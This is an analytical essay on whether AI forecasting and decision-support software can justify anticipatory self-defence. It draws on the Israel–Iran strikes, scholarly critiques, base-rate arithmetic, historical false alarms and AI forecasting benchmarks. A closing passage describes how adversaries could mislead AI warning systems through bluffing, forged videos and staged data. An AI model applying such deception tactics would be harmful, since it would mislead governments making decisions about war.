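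The public assessments were less alarming. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, said that American agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its Supreme Leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. On 12 June the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. These were good reasons for concern, but neither body said that Iran had decided to build or use a bomb.

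In its letter to the Security Council, quoted by Opinio Juris, Israel referred to "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". That is a forecast about Iran getting a weapon, whereas Schmitt's original test requires an adversary that has committed itself to an attack. Even with a system that predicted Iran's nuclear progress perfectly, Israel would also have needed to forecast that Iran would use the weapon and that diplomacy would fail.

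Schmitt went through his conditions in *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point. On intent, he relied on decades of Iranian threats and argued that the side making threats should bear the risk that others take them seriously. On capability, he treated the likelihood that Iran would soon acquire a weapon as enough, because Iran could then put the weapon underground and out of reach. He was more troubled by the availability of alternatives, since the United States and Iran had scheduled another round of talks for 15 June, two days after Israel struck.

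Schmitt concluded that the strikes did not satisfy the traditional, time-based test, but thought a lawyer could make a reasonable case either way under the last-window test. Although he designed that test, he could make the strikes fit it only by reading each condition liberally. He justified this partly by the scale of the danger, arguing that a state has more leeway when a mistake could end its existence. His reasoning resembles Grimal and Pollard's comparison of harms, in which a large enough danger can make up for a low probability.

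Other lawyers were more certain. Heller quotes Marko Milanovic as saying that this was not a tough case and that everyone knew the attack was illegal. A group of international law scholars said in a petition on Völkerrechtsblog, a German international law blog, that the claim of preventive self-defence had no legal basis. Zipperstein and Tucker, however, defended the strikes in *The Legality of Operation “Rising Lion”*, both as a response to attacks by Iran and its proxies since October 2023 and as anticipatory self-defence. They argued that critics had offered no credible alternative that would have removed the threat with less harm.

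States have rejected this kind of claim before. When Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and called it anticipatory self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of international law.

The 2025 strikes also made the remaining threat harder to assess. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Xu, 2025) reports that in mid-September the IAEA still could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, because inspectors had been unable to visit key sites since the attacks. Early force can damage the information needed for the next forecast.

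### Iran in 2026

The June 2025 fighting ended in a ceasefire after 12 days. Israel's foreign ministry later wrote that the operation had neutralised the threat for the time being. Eight months after the ceasefire, Israel and the United States attacked again, and both argued that an earlier conflict had never stopped. The IDF's *The Legality of Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) described the operation as part of an armed conflict that Iran had waged for years through allied armed groups, missiles, drones and cyber operations. The American legal adviser said the conflict had been under way since at least June 2025, in remarks that the Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) reproduces.

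Israel had already used this argument about the 2025 strikes. In *Operation "Rising Lion"*, Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued that the conflict made it unnecessary to examine the conditions for starting to use force. It added that Israel would have met those conditions anyway, because it faced an imminent armed attack. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Primacy of Jus in Bello in an Ongoing Armed Conflict* (2025) made a similar argument, and held that even if that argument failed, the strikes qualified as preventive self-defence.

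The claim that an existing conflict removes the need to justify new force has little support. Cohen (2025), in *Jus ad Bellum Applicability During ‘Ongoing Armed Conflicts’*, studied Israel's use of this claim in Gaza and found no basis for it in the sources of international law, particularly state practice. Schmitt accepted that Israel and Iran had long been at war, but still thought Israel needed a new justification for attacking nuclear sites after a relative lull.

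A more moderate version treats repeated attacks as one continuing episode, as the Lieber Institute's *Operation Rising Lion and the Self-Defense Condition of Immediacy* does. This version still applies the law of self-defence but gives a state more time to respond. Lawfare's *Rebutting the Case for Israel's June 2025 Strikes as Lawful Self-Defense* objects that accepting pauses of several months makes it harder to distinguish self-defence from preventive war. The objection is stronger for February 2026, eight months after the last major round of fighting.

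The ongoing-conflict argument convinced few international lawyers, but it is attractive to a government that wants to strike, because the government can point to past attacks and does not have to prove that its forecast of the next one is right.

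## The case that AI advice weakens restraint

Grimal and Pollard would change the law so that states could use force earlier. Other writers fear that AI advice could make wars easier to start even if the law stays the same and a person signs every order. Much of their work comes from a project that Erskine, a professor at the Australian National University, led from 2022 to 2025 with funding from Australia's Department of Defence.

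Erskine argues in *Before Algorithmic Armageddon* (2024) that leaders could comply less with limits on war while continuing to endorse them, often sincerely. She and others give several reasons for this, any of which could be right even if the rest are wrong.

### Forecasts treated as facts

The rules on starting a war require leaders to judge things that have not happened yet. An honest answer usually includes several possibilities and considerable doubt, but a decision-support system may give a single definite answer. This makes the judgement look more certain than it is, so a leader may believe that the conditions for using force exist when the software has only predicted them. Erskine calls this danger "predicted permissibility".

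In the invented case, State A's advisers might have argued for an hour about B's intentions and given their leader three plausible accounts. A figure of 90 per cent could end that discussion early. If this happened in several crises, officials might come to treat a high score as the definition of "imminent". A's government would then think it was following the law, even though it had changed the standard.

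The first premise, that leaders must make judgements about the future, follows from the rules. The other two, that the software hides uncertainty and that leaders give its estimates more weight than they deserve, are empirical. Better design could deal with the hidden uncertainty, for example by showing a range of outcomes. Whether leaders give the estimates too much weight depends on how people behave, and the evidence is mixed. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports an experiment on approving strikes during a war, in which he and two colleagues found no automation bias.

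Erskine and Miller expect leaders to trust language models too much because the models seem human. They deny that a model can exercise judgement or seek the truth, and say that models "always make things up", sometimes in a way that happens to match reality. This description of what models can do is out of date, as is Roscini's similar claim. But better models could make leaders' overconfidence in them worse. A leader who has seen a model solve difficult technical problems may trust it just as much about B's intentions, where the evidence is thin and there are few past cases to test it against.

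A leader might also receive more than one forecast. Erskine and Miller point out that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which may build separate systems and reach competing conclusions. They think this would add to a leader's difficulties in a crisis. It could also help, because a leader who saw the systems disagree would find it harder to remain falsely certain. That benefit would be lost if officials merged the results into one figure, or if a leader who already wanted war picked the forecast that best supported it.

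### A leader who feels less responsible

Erskine's other argument concerns "misplaced responsibility". If software appears to reason about whether a war is justified, leaders may think of it as sharing responsibility for the decision. They would then feel, in Erskine and Miller's phrase, "off the moral hook", and take less care.

Erskine considers this a mistake because existing machines are not moral agents, meaning that they cannot have duties or deserve blame. If this philosophical claim is right, the leader remains fully responsible whatever the software recommended. The rest of the argument is empirical. It assumes that leaders shift responsibility onto software, and that feeling responsible holds them back from war. The second assumption is plausible but not always true, since leaders also go to war because they feel responsible for protecting their people.

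Leaders can already blame human advisers, as some did over the faulty intelligence that preceded the invasion of Iraq in 2003. But a human adviser can also object, resign or testify to an inquiry, and may hesitate to recommend a war for fear of being wrong. Replacing an adviser with software removes a person who has a reason to hesitate.

States learn restraint partly from other states' criticism. Erskine and Miller also summarise an argument by Erskine and Davis that as AI systems spread through a government, they could weaken its ability to learn in this way. For example, after an unlawful strike a defence ministry might normally question its analysts' assumptions and change how it trains them. A ministry that relied on software might instead install an update and never discuss why other governments had objected. This hypothesis still needs testing, and AI systems could instead help a government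 learn, because a correction to shared software reaches every office at once.

### What "success" leaves out

Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, focuses more on what leaders learn to ask than on who feels responsible. He works within the just war tradition, a long-standing body of ethical thought about when war is justified and how it should be fought. One of its principles is that states should not go to war without a "reasonable prospect of success". War ruins innocent lives on a large scale, so starting one that will probably fail is wrong even if the cause is just.

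This principle seems well suited to software because it concerns a probability. Renic questions whether software can apply it well, partly because the estimate may be wrong. Much of what decides a war is hard to measure. One public ranking compares 145 militaries by their size, equipment, finances, geography and resources, but it cannot measure morale, will or luck. In February 2022, Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. A Ukrainian government that had relied on that forecast might have given up a lawful defence.

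The other reason is that "success" has no fixed meaning. For Ukraine it could mean recovering Crimea, recovering the territory Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Each definition gives a different probability, and a war fought for one of these goals may be poor evidence about a war fought for another. Either the system's builders or its user must choose a definition, and Renic fears that they will choose whatever is easiest to measure.

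He illustrates this with two wars fought without such systems. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics that were often inaccurate or irrelevant, and treated the number of enemy dead as a measure of progress. They paid too little attention to Vietnamese history and culture, and underestimated their opponents' willingness to keep fighting. In Libya in 2011, NATO's military victory over Muammar Gaddafi's government was never in doubt, and Renic thinks an AI system would have correctly predicted a quick win. But the country then fell apart politically, and slave markets appeared. He argues that leaders should judge success by whether a war can lead to a just peace.

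Libya is the clearest example of how optimising can mislead. A system might have estimated a 95 per cent chance of defeating Gaddafi's forces and a 20 per cent chance of a stable Libyan government five years later. Choosing the strategy most likely to bring military victory would not have made a stable government more likely, and might have made it less likely.

A government could ask for both figures. A current language model can also discuss a country's history and its likely post-war politics in prose, which answers part of Renic's complaint about measurable factors. His argument therefore depends on the empirical claim that governments with such tools will tend to ask the narrower question. Vietnam offers some support for this claim, but it also shows that officials can make the same mistake without AI. The models' own choices also give some reason for concern, since *The Prompt War*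 (2025) found that domestic support and the probability of success were the strongest predictors of whether a model chose to intervene.

Renic treats what would count as a just peace, and how many deaths it would be worth, as moral and political questions. A model can set out arguments about them, but somebody with authority still has to decide what harm the country will accept and impose on others. Renic wants leaders to bring to that decision a "tragic sensibility", an awareness that foresight is limited and that some injustices have no military remedy. He fears that leaders who expect software to give them an answer will lose this awareness.

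### Limited strikes and escalation

Renic accepts that governments are more likely to consult AI about limited force than about a full-scale war. Limited force includes a missile strike on an enemy leader, a special forces raid or a temporary no-fly zone. Some just war theorists have proposed separate principles for such cases. One of them, "the probability of escalation", discourages a limited strike that is likely to lead to open war. Daniel Brunstetter, whose book on limited force Renic discusses, calls for a "presumption against escalation". The UN Charter's limits still apply to limited force. Renic sympathises with critics who say that separate principles give states too much room to use limited force.

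Software might estimate an adversary's response without panic or rage, but Renic doubts that this would make limited force much safer. Violence tends to develop in ways that neither side planned, because each responds to the other. He also worries about "action bias", an irrational preference for doing something over doing nothing. Goalkeepers facing a penalty tend to dive even when they would do better to stand still. A screen that ranked six possible strikes by risk could similarly bias a leader towards striking, by drawing attention to which strike to choose instead of whether to strike at all.

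Renic's evidence for this is indirect. Apart from the goalkeepers, he cites reports that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by an AI system called Lavender in Gaza. He admits the parallel is imperfect. Those personnel were choosing targets within a war, whereas a leader deciding whether to start one would normally have more time and more advisers.

Optimising for a low risk of escalation could also replace a presumption against escalation with a limit on risk. Under the presumption, a leader holds back unless there is a strong reason to act. With a numerical estimate, the leader can set an acceptable level of risk, say 15 per cent, and approve anything below it. Suppose A carries out ten strikes over several years, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of starting a war. Every strike falls below the limit, but the chance that at least one starts a war is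 about 65 per cent.

### Cheaper and faster force

In *Military AI and the Specter of the Limitless War* (International Law Studies, *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law*, 2026), the international lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky argue that AI could remove a restraint that has little to do with leaders' judgement. The law on how to fight permits attacks on enemy forces but does not generally require them. Armies often attack less than they lawfully could, for moral or practical reasons or because they cannot find and strike every target. In an earlier essay, in *Autonomous Weapons and the Significance of Choosing Not to Use Force*, Shany and Shereshevsky call the legal limit a "ceiling" and the harm armies actually do a "floor".

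Decision-support software can narrow that gap. In Shereshevsky's example, a human-led process identifies 100 lawful targets a year, while an AI system produces 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. An army could then cause far more destruction without breaking the law. As one response, he suggests presuming that an AI-assisted strike is unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold.

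The argument concerns conduct during a war, but part of it also applies to starting one. Article 51 permits a state to use force in self-defence but does not require it to, and states sometimes choose not to. Israel, for example, did not retaliate when Iraq fired missiles at it in 1991. A government with better detection might find more occasions when it arguably had a right to strike, and better planning software would make it easier to act on them. If ignorance or lack of capacity now prevents some strikes, AI could lead to more of them even if the law and leaders' values stayed the same.

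How much difference this would make is an empirical question. Shereshevsky describes the argument as theoretical and leaves open whether bitterly hostile states would cause much less destruction without the software. In the earlier essay, he and Shany conceded that people using decision-support software can still choose not to attack. Their later argument is compatible with this, because a person who is free to refuse each target may still approve many more in total.

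A related objection is that technology makes war more likely by making it cheaper. Blanchard and Taddeo (2022) challenge this objection to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*. The effect of advisory software is even less certain. It could reduce the cost of planning an attack, but the war might cost more to fight if the adversary had similar software.

AI's effect on the incentive to strike first could be more dangerous when nuclear weapons are involved. States rely on hidden submarines and mobile launchers to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Erskine and Miller warn that AI-assisted surveillance could make these easier to find. One state might then see a chance to disarm its opponent, while the opponent might fear losing its weapons and want to use them early. Erskine and Miller do not expect AI to make a disarming strike feasible in the foreseeable future,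 and they accept that some of its effects could be stabilising. But even a mistaken belief that such a strike could work would be dangerous in a crisis.

Companies present speed as an advantage. For example, when OpenAI and the defence company Anduril announced a partnership in 2024, they promised "faster, more accurate decisions in high-pressure situations". Renic would deliberately keep decisions about war somewhat slow, so that people have time to weigh political, legal and moral considerations. He compares a highly efficient decision process to the supply chains that failed during the COVID-19 pandemic because they had no slack. His argument is persuasive for a decision to strike first, but less persuasive for intercepting a missile already in flight.

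In 2024, 61 states supported a non-binding blueprint on military AI that listed "lowering threshold of conflict" among the risks. In *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded*, Harper (2024) warns of a new era of "opportunistic warfare" but also says AI could help prevent conflict.

Some evidence suggests that better information can make serious conflict less likely. The forum post *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* reports that states with reconnaissance satellites are significantly less likely to be involved in high-casualty military disputes. One explanation is that satellites make surprise attacks harder and leave each side with fewer secrets about its strength. But this is only a correlation, and states with satellites differ from others in many ways. According to the post, better prediction would probably not have the same effect, because states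 would try harder to mislead one another's systems.

### The comparison with human leaders

The obvious reply to these arguments is that leaders without AI have often decided badly. Renic himself calls their record "dismal". They have repeatedly overestimated their chance of victory and underestimated the losses, including in wars of self-defence and humanitarian interventions. Revenge, fear and frustration have driven states into reckless wars, and advisers have reinforced one another's mistakes. On this view, critics must show that leaders would make worse decisions with AI advice than they make now, not just that the advice is flawed.

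The claim that AI makes wars easier to start should be judged by that comparison. Shany and Shereshevsky accept a version of the comparison even for autonomous weapons, which they oppose more strongly than advisory software. They concede that the benefits could outweigh their objections if such weapons were extremely successful at reducing harm.

Renic answers that combining a person with a machine changes how the person thinks, so the result may not have the strengths of both. He adds that an AI system may be as unreliable as a human adviser, while its errors are harder to find and correct. Human feelings can also prevent violence. Shany and Shereshevsky note that soldiers sometimes spare an enemy out of compassion, or for no clear reason. A leader's fear of war may have a similar effect. Erskine and Miller add that states assume human caution when they interpret one another's threats and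 signals, and may misjudge a government whose decisions depend heavily on software.

These answers show that AI advice could make decisions worse, but not that it does. The supporters' reply is also unproven, because a proud or frightened leader still decides how to use the software's dispassionate forecast. Much depends on how the leader combines the forecast with their own judgement. Suppose that in 100 crises in which no attack is coming, the leader alone would wrongly want to strike in ten, and the software would wrongly recommend a strike in ten. If their errors are independent and A strikes only when the leader wants to and the software recommends it, there will be about one mistaken war. If A strikes when either condition is met, there will be about 19. When the leader and the software rely on the same faulty intelligence, their errors will overlap more and the two rules will give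 more similar results.

AI advice can strengthen restraint if a government uses it as an additional check on the leader, but it can weaken restraint if it becomes another reason to strike. If both the leader and the AI had to agree before a strike, the state would also fail to act in some cases where an attack really was coming.

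## Whether an attack can be forecast well enough to act on

Software is a useful check on a leader only if the government knows how often the software is wrong. That is hard to establish for attacks by one state on another, because they are rare. Their rarity also means that a system can classify almost every situation correctly and still be wrong in most of its warnings.

### Why most warnings of a rare event are false

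Suppose a government tests a warning system on 10,000 months of serious tension with a rival, 20 of which ended in an attack. The system catches 95 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,980 months. That gives 19 true warnings and about 200 false ones, so a warning is right about 9 per cent of the time.

A company selling this system could truthfully call it 98 per cent accurate, since it classifies 98 per cent of months correctly, but a system that never gave a warning would be 99.8 per cent accurate.

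The trouble comes from the base rate, the share of examined situations in which an attack occurs, which here is 0.2 per cent. Quiet months outnumber attacks by about 500 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. If the system flagged only 0.1 per cent of quiet months, it would raise about ten false alarms, and its warnings would be correct about 66 per cent of the time. Catching more attacks would hardly help. If the system caught all 20 but still flagged 2 per cent of quiet months, its warnings would be correct only about 9 per cent of the time.

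Other evidence can make a warning more credible. If a trusted source had already led analysts to put the chance of attack this month at 10 per cent, a warning from the original system would raise it to about 84 per cent. That figure holds only if the source and the system are independent. If the system had used the source's report, the analysts would be counting the same evidence twice.

The original system is much better at indicating when an attack is unlikely. It gives no warning in about 9,780 months, and only one of those ends in an attack. That might be useful for reassuring a frightened government.

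### How likely an attack has to be

How far a government can rely on a warning also depends on what it would lose by being wrong. Let p be the probability that an attack is coming, given everything the government knows. Striking first averts harm A (a quantity here, not State A) if an attack was coming, and causes harm W if none was. The expected harm averted is p × A, and the expected harm caused is (1 − p) × W. Striking lowers expected harm overall only if the first is larger, which means that p must exceed W/(A + W).

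A is the net saving, meaning the harm of the enemy's attack minus the harm of striking first. In the earlier example, the attack does 100 units of harm and the first strike does 60, so A is 40 and W is 60, which gives the same 60 per cent threshold.

When A and W are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, so a warning that is right 66 per cent of the time would pass. A warning that is right 9 per cent of the time would pass only if A were more than about ten times W, which a government that feared a nuclear attack could easily believe. If that government struck after every warning in the example, it would attack about 200 times when nothing was coming to forestall 19 real attacks.

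Passing this test does not make a strike lawful. The test compares striking now with doing nothing, so it leaves out the alternatives that necessity requires the state to consider. It also ignores imminence, because a 70 per cent chance of attack tonight and a 70 per cent chance next year give the same answer. And a government may count its own dead more heavily than its rival's when it sets A and W. Failing the test is more informative, because a government whose own figures show that waiting would do less harm will struggle to argue that it needed to strike.

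Weak warnings can still justify less drastic measures. Taking another satellite image or telephoning the rival's leader does little harm if no attack is coming, so W is small and a 9 per cent chance is more than enough to justify either. Putting forces on alert is riskier, because the rival may take it for preparation to attack.

### Detecting a launch

Detecting an attack that has started is easier than predicting one. A missile launch produces a plume that infrared satellites can detect, and radar can track the missile. Even so, launch detection has produced false alarms.

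The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes several false alarms at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow got into NORAD's live warning display. Ten fighter aircraft took off, and so did the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, without him on board. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was told by telephone that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, and then that the number was 2,200. He was a minute from calling President Carter when his military assistant rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Kimball (2019) dates this call to 3 June 1980 instead.

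NORAD gave more false warnings on 3 and 6 June 1980, which the Pentagon blamed on a failed computer chip worth 46 cents. NORAD's routine messages reported zero missiles, but the fault replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the messages reported 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. Earlier, in 1960, a radar in Greenland had reported an attack after picking up echoes from the moon. *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), also from the National Security Archive, describes a false report on 3 October 1979 of a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon.

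In November 1979 and June 1980, officers could check the warning against the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. Requiring a second, independent source of evidence to agree makes a warning much more reliable. If the government in the example used two systems with independent errors, each with the original error rates, and acted only when both gave a warning, it would get about 18 true warnings and four false ones. A joint warning would therefore be right about 82 per cent of the time.

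Harold Brown, the US Secretary of Defense, told Carter that another malfunction might produce another false alert, but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable action. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved the Oko satellite warning in 1983, was such a safeguard. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident, arguing that the American false alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. The response to a false alarm is also dangerous. When reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with their own, an unnamed official could not promise that they wouldn't.

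The law is also simpler for launch detection, because missiles in flight already count as an attack under way. Warning systems are therefore most reliable when the legal case for force is strongest. To strike before a launch, a government must forecast what its rival intends, which no sensor can confirm.

### A computer model of American intentions

The Soviet Union tried to use a computer to forecast a nuclear attack. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, gives the fullest account. In the mid-1970s the KGB, the Soviet security service, developed a model called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It reportedly held 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, and about 200 KGB employees kept it up to date. The KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, that it could no longer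 assess the balance of power without such a model.

VRYAN gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and rated Soviet power against it. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, with a comfortable margin at 70. They regarded 40 as critical, and by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. A partly censored sentence in the Board's report mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model.

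VRYAN was flawed because it measured strength and treated the result as evidence of intention. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might be inclined to attack if it gained decisive superiority. They therefore read a falling score as a growing danger, whatever Washington was planning. More data or faster computers would not have corrected this assumption.

The designers also drew on a single war, reportedly choosing the factors they believed had been decisive in the Second World War. The Soviet Union was running a wider intelligence effort, Operation RYAN, to look for signs of a Western first strike. A CIA study (1997) found that memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 had influenced the operation, and that the KGB abandoned its normal caution in collecting such signs.

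It is unclear how much VRYAN affected Soviet leaders. The Board suspected that VRYAN appealed to them because it appeared scientific and almost all of them had trained as engineers. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that fear of war reached the Politburo and the General Staff in autumn 1983. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to be afraid, such as NATO's deployment of Pershing II missiles, which Soviet planners thought could reach Moscow with about eight minutes' warning. VRYAN shows how designers can build their fears into a forecasting model, but it is weaker evidence that such a model nearly caused a war.

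American analysts also misread intentions, without relying on a computer. In two 1984 intelligence estimates, they said that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board concluded that the Soviet fear had been real and that the estimates given to the president had understated the risk. It wanted analysts to present several possible explanations, each with a rough probability and an estimate of the harm from wrongly rejecting it.

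Even if analysts thought it unlikely that Soviet leaders were afraid, ignoring a real fear could have been disastrous. This reasoning is similar to that behind the W/(A + W) rule, but here it favoured caution. In November 1983, during the NATO exercise Able Archer, some Soviet forces moved to an unusual level of alert. The officers running the exercise did nothing in response. The Board thought they had acted correctly, but from instinct rather than because anyone had told them what the Soviet alert might mean.

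### "Days of advanced warning"

The US military made some of the boldest public claims for AI warning in July 2021, after the third of its Global Information Dominance Experiments. General Glen VanHerck, the head of US Northern Command, said the technology gave "days of advanced warning", according to Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021). His command ran the exercise with all 11 American combatant commands, and it involved an unnamed rival of similar strength and threats to supply routes such as the Panama Canal.

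He gave the example of software that counts the cars in a car park near a rival's facility. When the number changes by more than a set amount, the software issues an alert, and the military can point another satellite at the site. This saves time because an analyst might otherwise not look at the images for days. But more cars don't necessarily mean an attack is coming, so someone still has to work out why more people are at the site.

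The Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021) gives no accuracy figures and notes that much of the experiment was classified. No public evidence therefore shows how many alerts were false or how often an unusual number of cars preceded anything hostile. An exercise could not have settled this, because no real adversary was deciding whether to attack.

Weak evidence would be enough for most of the uses VanHerck described. In remarks quoted by The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he said that a few days' notice would let him position forces and send messages to deter a rival. He also stressed that "machines aren't making decisions".

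### How accurate conflict forecasts are

Academic researchers publish more about their accuracy, but they mostly forecast something other than whether an attack will happen. ViEWS, a conflict early-warning project, predicts the number of deaths in armed conflict. Its 2023/24 competition attracted 13 research institutions, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo. They had to forecast deaths for July 2024 to June 2025, before anyone could know the answers. They also had to assign probabilities to a range of possible death tolls, because a government might prepare differently if ten deaths were likely but there was a small chance of 1,000.

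Forecasting deaths in an existing war is easier than predicting a new one, because violence tends to continue where it is already happening. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) presents a model that captures most future deaths by looking only at areas with deaths in the previous 12 months, but it cannot predict conflict elsewhere. According to the paper, a general model trained to minimise its errors is unlikely to predict the start of a conflict, because the reward for getting such a rare event right is too small compared with the risk of being wrong. A first strike between states at peace is such an event. The paper suggests scoring models separately on new conflicts and rewarding them heavily for predicting one.

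Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested whether models could predict an escalation, meaning a 30-day period in which deaths rose above 130 per cent of their recent level. The test used 660 cases from 22 countries, of which 132 were escalations. A simple statistical model performed best overall, using 11 measures of recent violence and no information about which country each case came from. It detected about 59 per cent of the escalations, and about 30 per cent of its warnings were correct.

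Two language models did worse overall. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five that occurred, including Israel's in October 2023. The simple model predicted all five but also gave 17 false alarms. Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in every case from the seven countries with the least news coverage. These are old models, and Nemkova gave them only the country's name and the dates. Adding recent figures on violence made their overall results worse. The test is weak evidence about how well current systems that can search for information would do.

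The simple model's results are more useful for showing the base-rate problem. One in five of Nemkova's cases was an escalation, and *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) used a similar test set, with 21 per cent. Attacks are about 100 times rarer than that in the example of 10,000 crisis-months. A system with the same error rates as Nemkova's simple model would be right in fewer than one in 250 of its warnings in that example. A system built to predict attacks might well do better, but it would have to reduce false alarms enormously before most of its warnings were right.

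### What AI forecasters can do now

General AI forecasters have improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081.

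That gap has since closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026. The comparison relies partly on extrapolation, because the superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024. Direct contests show similar results. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time.

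A government that wants a probability for a political event therefore has good reason to consult these systems. But a good average score does not show that a system can predict rare attacks. In the 10,000 crisis-months, a forecaster who always put the chance of attack at zero would miss every attack and still have a Brier score of 0.002, which is far better than any score on ForecastBench.

Decisions about force also require conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if something else happens first. To judge necessity, for example, a leader needs to know whether B would stand down if A took its evidence to the Security Council. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there thought in November 2026 that AI was still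 worse at them than the best superforecasters.

Predicting what an action will cause is harder still. Suppose B attacks more often in months when A has mobilised its army. A's mobilisation might provoke the attacks, or A might mobilise because it already sees that B is dangerous. A cannot work out whether to mobilise from a forecast based on the pattern alone. AI forecasts also have not been shown to be accurate many years ahead, which is a problem for Grimal and Pollard's proposal to act on an eight-year warning.

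Li, Li and Zhou (2026) provide some direct evidence about forecasting the start of a war. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, they gave language models the news available at 11 points in the Iran war, starting on 27 February, the day before the first strikes. The war began after the models' training had ended, so they could not have memorised what happened. Some predicted escalation before the fighting started. The models were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on ambiguous political ones, and at first they tended to predict rapid containment.

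This result is encouraging for AI warning, but it comes from a single crisis that ended in war. To estimate the models' false alarm rate, researchers would also have to test them on many crises that did not lead to war.

### Too few attacks to learn from

Deeks and colleagues doubted in 2018 that there was enough accurate historical data to build predictive algorithms for decisions about force. Older records are harder to find and often not in electronic form. They also quoted a US defence report's more optimistic view that huge datasets might soon make early warning achievable. Governments now have far more satellite images, messages and news reports to analyse, but this extra material does not increase the number of past attacks an algorithm can learn from.

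Because there have been few attacks, a forecasting system is hard to test as well as to train. If a system detected 19 of 20 past attacks, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75 per cent to almost 100 per cent. False alarms are easier to count, but the acceptable rate is very low. To be 95 per cent confident that the monthly rate was below 0.1 per cent, a government would need about 3,000 quiet months without a false alarm, or 250 years of watching one rival. It could combine data on many rivals, but the signs that preceded an attack by one might not predict an attack by another.

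Language models are also hard to test on past wars, because their training data may include the outcome. Li and colleagues cite research showing that telling a model to ignore what it learned in training does not reliably solve this. Developers could use a model trained only on material from before the war, or wait for new crises, but there will not be many of those.

Even the historical record can be misleading. Suppose A receives a warning, reinforces its border and no attack comes. The warning may have been false, or the reinforcements may have deterred B. Whoever labels this case for the next version of the system has to guess which. If B was deterred but the case is labelled a false alarm, the system will learn to ignore real signs of an attack.

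Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, conclude that realistic tests of military AI may be impossible until people make real decisions and live with the consequences. This applies especially to a system that advises on starting a war. A government could run the system for years without acting on its warnings and compare them with what happened, but after ten years it would have only 120 months of results for each rival.

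### Bluffing, forgery and poisoned data

An adversary also has reasons to make itself hard to predict. A government that threatens force to win a concession may move the same troops and issue the same warnings as one that intends to invade, because a bluff is meant to look like preparation for an attack. Its leader may not have decided whether to attack, in which case a system has no settled intention to discover, and the decision may depend on how the other side responds. A false prediction of an attack could even cause one, if the state that relied on it mobilised and the adversary then struck out of fear.

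Assaad and Williams cite a 2020 wargaming study in which AI systems were poor at understanding the signals people send to deter an attack, which made escalation more likely. Today's language models, which came after that study, are much better at interpreting what people say, but they still cannot detect a decision to attack before anyone has made it.

Deception differs from bluffing because the adversary tries to mislead the software itself. If B knew that A was counting cars outside a military headquarters, it could bring staff in by bus before an attack, or fill the car park every few weeks until A stopped paying attention. Deeks and colleagues warn that states and armed groups could forge messages, including videos of commanders ordering an attack. A third state that wanted A and B to fight could do the same. A government might detect one forged video, but it would have more trouble if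 the same adversary had also tampered with its other sources so that they agreed with the forgery.

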